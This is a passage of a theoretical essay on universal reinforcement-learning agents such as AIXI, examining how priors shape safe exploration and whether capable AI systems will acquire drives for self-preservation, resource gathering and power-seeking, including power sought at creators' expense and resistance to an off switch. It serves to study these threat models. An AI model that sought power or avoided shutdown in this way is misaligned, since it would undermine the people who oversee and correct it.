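Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can always return to where it was, as in the ergodic decision processes described earlier. The agent then loses only time when it makes a mistake, and exploration can correct a bad prior without risking destruction. The assumption is reasonable for a program that learns a video game and restarts after each loss, or for a driving agent that practises in a simulator. Cohen and colleagues compare it with another common simplification, that random noise follows a bell curve. Methods that assume such noise often do only slightly worse when it has a different shape, but an algorithm that assumes it can recover from any mistake has no reason to avoid irreversible ones.

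A more cautious approach is to take only actions that probably allow a return to the current state. Cohen and colleagues list this among existing methods of safe exploration. For an action that nobody has tried, however, the agent has to use its model of the world to estimate the probability of returning, so the estimate depends on its prior or on what it assumes about similar actions.

Kosoy's 2019 work on delegative reinforcement learning gives the agent a mentor in an environment that may contain traps but has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which state it is in. The agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. According to Cohen and colleagues, its regret stays finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. This guarantee is much stronger than matching the mentor in the limit. But in a complex environment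 an agent hardly ever sees the same state twice, so it would almost never have seen the mentor act in its current state.

Cohen and colleagues also suggest that designers could make an environment safe to explore for a limited time, as parents do for a child. A child may break an arm but should have no opportunity to break her neck. By the time she leaves this protection, her beliefs should be accurate enough for her to judge which unknown dangers to avoid. The parents, however, have to judge which accidents are fatal without having tried them.

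## What the results mean for claims about predictable drives

Safety researchers have also used ideal agents to predict how capable AI systems will behave. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that certain drives will appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design". He called them drives because they are "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He expected systems that pursue goals to have drives to model and improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. These drives could lead a system with a harmless goal to do harm.

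In 2012 Nick Bostrom defined a related idea, the convergent instrumental goal, as one whose attainment helps an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" (quoted in Tarsney, 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). The standard example is survival, since an agent must exist to fetch coffee or make paperclips.

Some researchers expect such behaviour from AIXI itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write that AIXI would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they gave it. They cite a 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne. If they are right, one can argue for drives in real systems from three premises:

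1. As AI systems become more capable, they come closer to ideal maximizers of expected utility.
2. AIXI is such an ideal maximizer.
3. In most situations, AIXI does best by keeping itself in operation and gaining resources.

Leike and Hutter do not discuss drives in their 2015 paper, but their theorem on dogmatic priors applies directly to this argument.

### Standing still and gathering without need

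The theorem is compatible with the claim that capable systems come to maximize expected utility. Some researchers defend that claim by arguing that any other agent is open to sure losses, which training would penalize. Tarsney doubts this argument. But even if it is correct, we can infer little about behaviour from it, because an agent with a dogmatic prior also maximizes expected utility perfectly. Such an agent avoids every loss it foresees, and does badly only because of what it expects from actions it never takes.

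Treating AIXI as one ideal agent is a problem because nobody can say what it does in most situations without first choosing a prior.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.5 per step for standing still. It can also spend one step without reward on gathering tools, which raise its reward to 0.8 per step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, gathering has a value of 0.79 and standing still has a value of 0.5, so an agent that knows these facts gathers the tools. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior for standing still, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it values gathering at no more than 0.07 and stands still forever.

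It is just as easy to build the reverse case, in which the tools are useless and each step of gathering gives a reward of 0.3 while standing still gives 0.5. With a dogmatic prior for gathering at every step, AIXI expects 0.3 if it continues and at most 0.05 if it stops. It therefore collects tools forever and gets 0.2 less per step than it would by standing still.

Even the drive for self-preservation can fail, although an agent earns no reward after death. Suppose the agent can press its own off switch, and the ordinary mixture assigns a probability of 0.001 to the agent surviving and earning 0.5 per step afterwards. Pressing is then worth 0.0005. With a dogmatic prior for pressing and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, refusing is worth less than 0.0001. AIXI therefore presses the switch, since it expects almost no reward either way but slightly more from pressing.

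All of these agents are universal Bayesian agents, so we cannot predict from that description alone whether an agent will have the drives. An agent will still generally gather tools and avoid the off switch if its prior, updated on its history, makes the tools look useful and the switch look fatal. This is close to trivial, and the interesting question is whether capable systems will have such beliefs.

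Defenders of the drives can reply that a machine that did nothing because it expected acting to lead to hell would not count as capable in any ordinary sense. Omohundro's claim concerns "sufficiently advanced" systems, and being capable in that sense requires roughly accurate beliefs about the consequences of actions. This reply seems right to me in substance, but it moves the argument away from AIXI, because a universal prior does not guarantee accurate beliefs about untried actions.

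The reply is weakest where a system has no experience of its own. A system can be accurate about everything it has tried and still be wrong about its own permanent shutdown, which it cannot have experienced. It may learn a good deal from the shutdown of other systems, but AIXI's model of its own death shows how misleading first-hand experience can be.

### What death is worth

The environments in AIXI's class may give probabilities that sum to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. After history $h$ and action $a$, that chance in environment $\nu$ is

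$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid ha).$$

If no percept arrives, the agent has nothing to respond to and the interaction stops. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward maximizer values this outcome the same as a state that gives reward 0 forever.

Because the value of death is fixed at 0, the agent's behaviour depends on how its designers write down the rewards. Normally, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change any choice, so an agent that prefers 0.9 to 0.3 also prefers −0.1 to −0.7. But death stays at 0, so subtracting 1 from rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 turns death from the worst option into the best.

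Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a value above 0, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They conclude that "the reward range parameterises a universal agent's self-preservation drive".

They tentatively suggest using this for safety. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it could improve itself into a superintelligence. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a relatively safe means of self-destruction is a significant design problem.

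A bad prior could also defeat the scheme. Suppose the agent gets −0.4 per step, and its prior gives a weight of 10/11 to an environment where any attempt to end itself fails and brings −1 forever. An attempt is then worth at most about −0.91, so the agent carries on. This can happen because the agent's prior determines which actions it expects to be fatal, while the reward range determines how good or bad death is for it.

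Experience further distorts the beliefs of an agent that has to learn its environment. Let $\mu$ be a true environment with some risk of death, and let $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ be a safe copy in which the probabilities of the non-fatal outcomes are rescaled to sum to 1. Each time the agent survives a risky step, the weight of $\mu$ falls relative to the weight of $\mu_{\text{norm}}$. Only the agent's death could shift the weights the other way, and the agent cannot learn from that.

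With a 1% risk at every step and equal starting weights on these two environments alone, the dangerous one has a weight of about 1% after 459 steps. An agent that knew the risk would give up almost half its reward for complete protection, but the learner would now give up about half a percent, although the danger is the same. The prior affects how long the weight takes to fall this far. If the dangerous environment starts with a thousand times the weight of the safe one, it takes 1,146 steps.

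Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to zero along its actual history if the true environment is computable. AIXI's beliefs about actions it doesn't take need not change. If one action is safe and the other is a jump off a cliff, an AIXI that never jumps gains no evidence about the cliff and can go on expecting the jump to kill it. AIXI therefore becomes careless about risks it has survived but may stay cautious about those it has avoided, and a single drive to survive describes neither pattern well.

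### Histories that end

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability should count as death. They know of no strong argument that a program tends to stop producing predictions just when the agent dies. They offer another reading, in which the missing probability expresses ignorance about what comes next and could belong to any continuation of the history. A pessimistic agent then assigns it to the least favourable continuation. The Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities need not add up, gives this pessimistic value.

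If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two readings agree, because the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever. Otherwise they can disagree, as in one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples. In it, action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but ends the history half the time. The discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| How the agent values a history that ends | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
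|---|---|---|
| As death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| As ignorance, with the lowest reward (1) from then on | 1 | 4/3 |

An agent that treats the end of a history as death plays safe, while one that treats it as ignorance takes the risk. However, shifting the rewards can change the first agent's choice. Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards leaves them positive, at 0.4 and 1.4, but makes the risky policy worth 0.47 and the safe one 0.4, so the agent takes the risk. Such shifts don't affect the second agent's choice, because the worst reward it assumes moves with the others. Wyeth and Hutter caution that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, so a third agent might value the same ending differently.

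AIXI can be generalized to maximize any continuous utility function of its history, where continuity means that what happens very late can make only a small difference. Without that condition, an optimal policy may not exist. For example, if an agent gets a utility of $1 - 1/t$ for acting for the first time at step $t$, waiting one more step is always better. A designer can give each finite history its own utility, and can therefore choose the utility of dying.

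### Fear of hell or dislike of leaving

With this wider class of utility functions, a designer can substitute a change in the agent's goals for a change in its beliefs, because making an environment more probable affects choices in the same way as making its outcomes more important. The original AIXI does not allow this, because a reward of 1 counts the same in every environment.

The dogmatic prior gives an exact example. Let $\xi$ be the ordinary mixture, $\xi'$ the dogmatic mixture for a policy $\pi$, and $\sigma$ any policy the agent might follow. The punishing environment pays nothing after the first departure from $\pi$, so adding the two parts of the mixture gives

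$$V^\sigma_{\xi'} = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2\,\Gamma_1}\;\mathbb{E}^\sigma_\xi\Big[\sum_{k \geq 1} \gamma_k\, m_k\, r_k\Big],$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if all actions up to step $k$ agree with $\pi$, and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ otherwise. The factor in front is the same for every policy, so it has no influence on which policy is best.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one can describe the agent as a reward maximizer that believes departing from $\pi$ leads to hell with probability 10/11. One can equally well describe it as an agent with the ordinary mixture's beliefs that cares only one eleventh as much about any reward it gets after departing. Both descriptions imply the same actions after every possible history, so no experiment on the agent's behaviour can decide between them, even if an operator forces it to depart.

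An observer cannot infer an agent's goals from its behaviour without assuming something about its beliefs. Someone who watches the agent stand still for a reward of 0.5 per step, when using nearby tools would earn it 0.8, might conclude that it dislikes tools. Its behaviour cannot rule that out, but if the observer knows that engineers built the agent to maximize reward, the better conclusion is that it expects something terrible to happen if it touches the tools.

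The trade-off also weakens the theorem's challenge to the drives. A dogmatic AIXI behaves exactly like an agent with sensible beliefs and an odd goal, and Bostrom's definition allows for odd goals because it covers only a wide range of goals, not all of them. Omohundro's claim about "any design" is more vulnerable. The theorem shows that exceptions exist but not how common they are. Estimating that requires a probability distribution over goals, beliefs, or both.

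### Formal results on power

Later work has tried to prove that agents seek power. Power-seeking covers most of the proposed drives, since survival and resources both increase what an agent can do. Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems in 2021 under which optimal policies tend to seek power, and Tarsney proves related results in a more general setting. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) claim in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that universal agents seek power. These arguments differ mainly in what they assume about beliefs and goals.

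| Argument | Beliefs | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Accurate, since the policy is optimal in the actual environment | Discounted rewards attached to the states of a finite environment |
| Tarsney | Fixed, with known probabilities for every chance event | Any utility function over final outcomes, drawn at random |
| Hayashi and Takahashi | Any prior with a positive weight on the true environment | Reward, with an added term that rewards closeness to the optimal policy |

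Tarsney argues that the earlier theorems assume too much about goals or situations to support the general claim. One theorem, for example, assumes that the agent allocates resources among separate regions by fixed rules. In his own model, the agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximizes expected utility. To represent complete ignorance about what the agent wants, he draws its utility function from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function and almost never produces an agent indifferent between all outcomes.

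In this setting, a position gives an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. Suppose one door lets the agent pick outcome X or outcome Y, and the other leads only to X. Ignoring exact ties, half of all random agents prefer Y and take the first door. The other half get X either way and choose a door at random, so three quarters of all agents take the first door, which gives more power. When one position extends the other's range in every direction, the random agent chooses it with probability 1.

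Survival fits this scheme, with some idealization. A living agent could get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, so staying alive offers at least as many lotteries. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore it.

J. Dmitri Gallow objected that results based on a similar definition of power are uninteresting because the definition itself makes power useful. Tarsney replies that it is a substantive prediction that an agent may take risks or make sacrifices to gain power. He concedes that real options rarely include one another so neatly, and he proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents choose.

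His proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 1/3. In the other, it can raise one outcome to probability 1/2 and gets each of the rest with probability 1/6. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is happy with only one gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Which position a random agent prefers therefore depends on whether agents are mostly easy or mostly hard to please. This matters less for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent wants such power unless its prospects are already good or the attempt has too large a downside.

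A dogmatic prior limits the value an agent expects from departing from $\pi$, even if departing would bring absolute power, so the usefulness of power does not guarantee that the agent will seek it.

This does not contradict Tarsney's theorems, because they concern the choices an agent believes it has. A dogmatic agent believes that touching the tools leads to hell with probability 10/11, and that standing still for now lets it touch them later or never. If a one-step delay makes no difference, standing still offers more lotteries, so a random agent with these beliefs is more likely to stand still. It prefers what it believes is power, even though it looks from outside like an agent that has given power up.

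Predicting that agents will seek power therefore requires assuming that their beliefs are at least slightly accurate. Suppose we were as ignorant about an agent's beliefs as Tarsney is about its goals, so that for any belief it might have about two doors, it was equally likely to have the same belief with the doors swapped. Then it would be equally likely to choose either door, whichever really led to more power. This is the indifference prior's effect again, but across many agents. But if a tenth of agents have accurate beliefs and always choose the door that leads to more power, and the rest split evenly, 55% of agents choose that door. A small share of well-informed agents is enough to produce a tendency, and that share should be much larger among capable systems.

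### A proof that asks little of the prior

Hayashi and Takahashi build on Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions instead of searching all possible futures. Hayashi and Takahashi connect it with empowerment, which measures in bits how much control an agent's actions give it over what happens next. An agent that can reliably choose among eight distinguishable results has an empowerment of 3 bits, and one whose actions make no difference has none. Their central equation is

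$$\mathcal{E} = \mathcal{I} - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the empowerment over the next $k$ steps, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the variational empowerment, an estimate of $\mathcal{I}$. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is never negative and measures how far the agent's prediction $\zeta$ of its own actions is from the optimal policy $\pi^*$. It goes to zero as the agent learns. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that variational empowerment reaches its maximum, and that universal agents therefore seek power as a direct consequence of how they learn, in addition to any instrumental reasons.

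The Self-AIXI paper assumes that the prior gives the true environment a positive weight and that the agent's set of candidate policies contains $\pi^*$. Every universal prior, including every dogmatic one, meets the first condition. $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy in the agent's own mixture, but it may be far from optimal in the true environment. With a dogmatic prior for pulling arm A, $\pi^*$ pulls arm A. Self-AIXI can learn to predict that it will pull arm A, so the divergence vanishes and the agent satisfies the conditions while ignoring arm B forever. The paper's background section also states that AIXI eventually behaves optimally whenever the true environment has a positive weight, which both Orseau's result and the dogmatic prior contradict.

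The argument has a gap even with a good prior. When the divergence reaches zero, the equation reduces to $\mathcal{E} = \mathcal{I}$. The estimate then matches the agent's current empowerment, but this does not imply that the agent will move to a place where it would have more. Suppose an agent must choose once between two rooms. One has a single lever that gives a reward of 0.9 per step, and the other has eight levers that switch on different lights and each give 0.5. An AIXI agent with accurate beliefs enters the room with one lever and soon predicts its own actions perfectly. The divergence is then zero, but so is the agent's empowerment, which would have been 3 bits in the other room.

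Hayashi and Takahashi also give a more intuitive argument. If two regions offer the same short-term reward, an agent that seeks only reward may be indifferent between them, while one that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more control. This applies to agents designed with a bonus for empowerment, which AIXI lacks. AIXI prefers the region with more control only if its prior leads it to expect more reward there.
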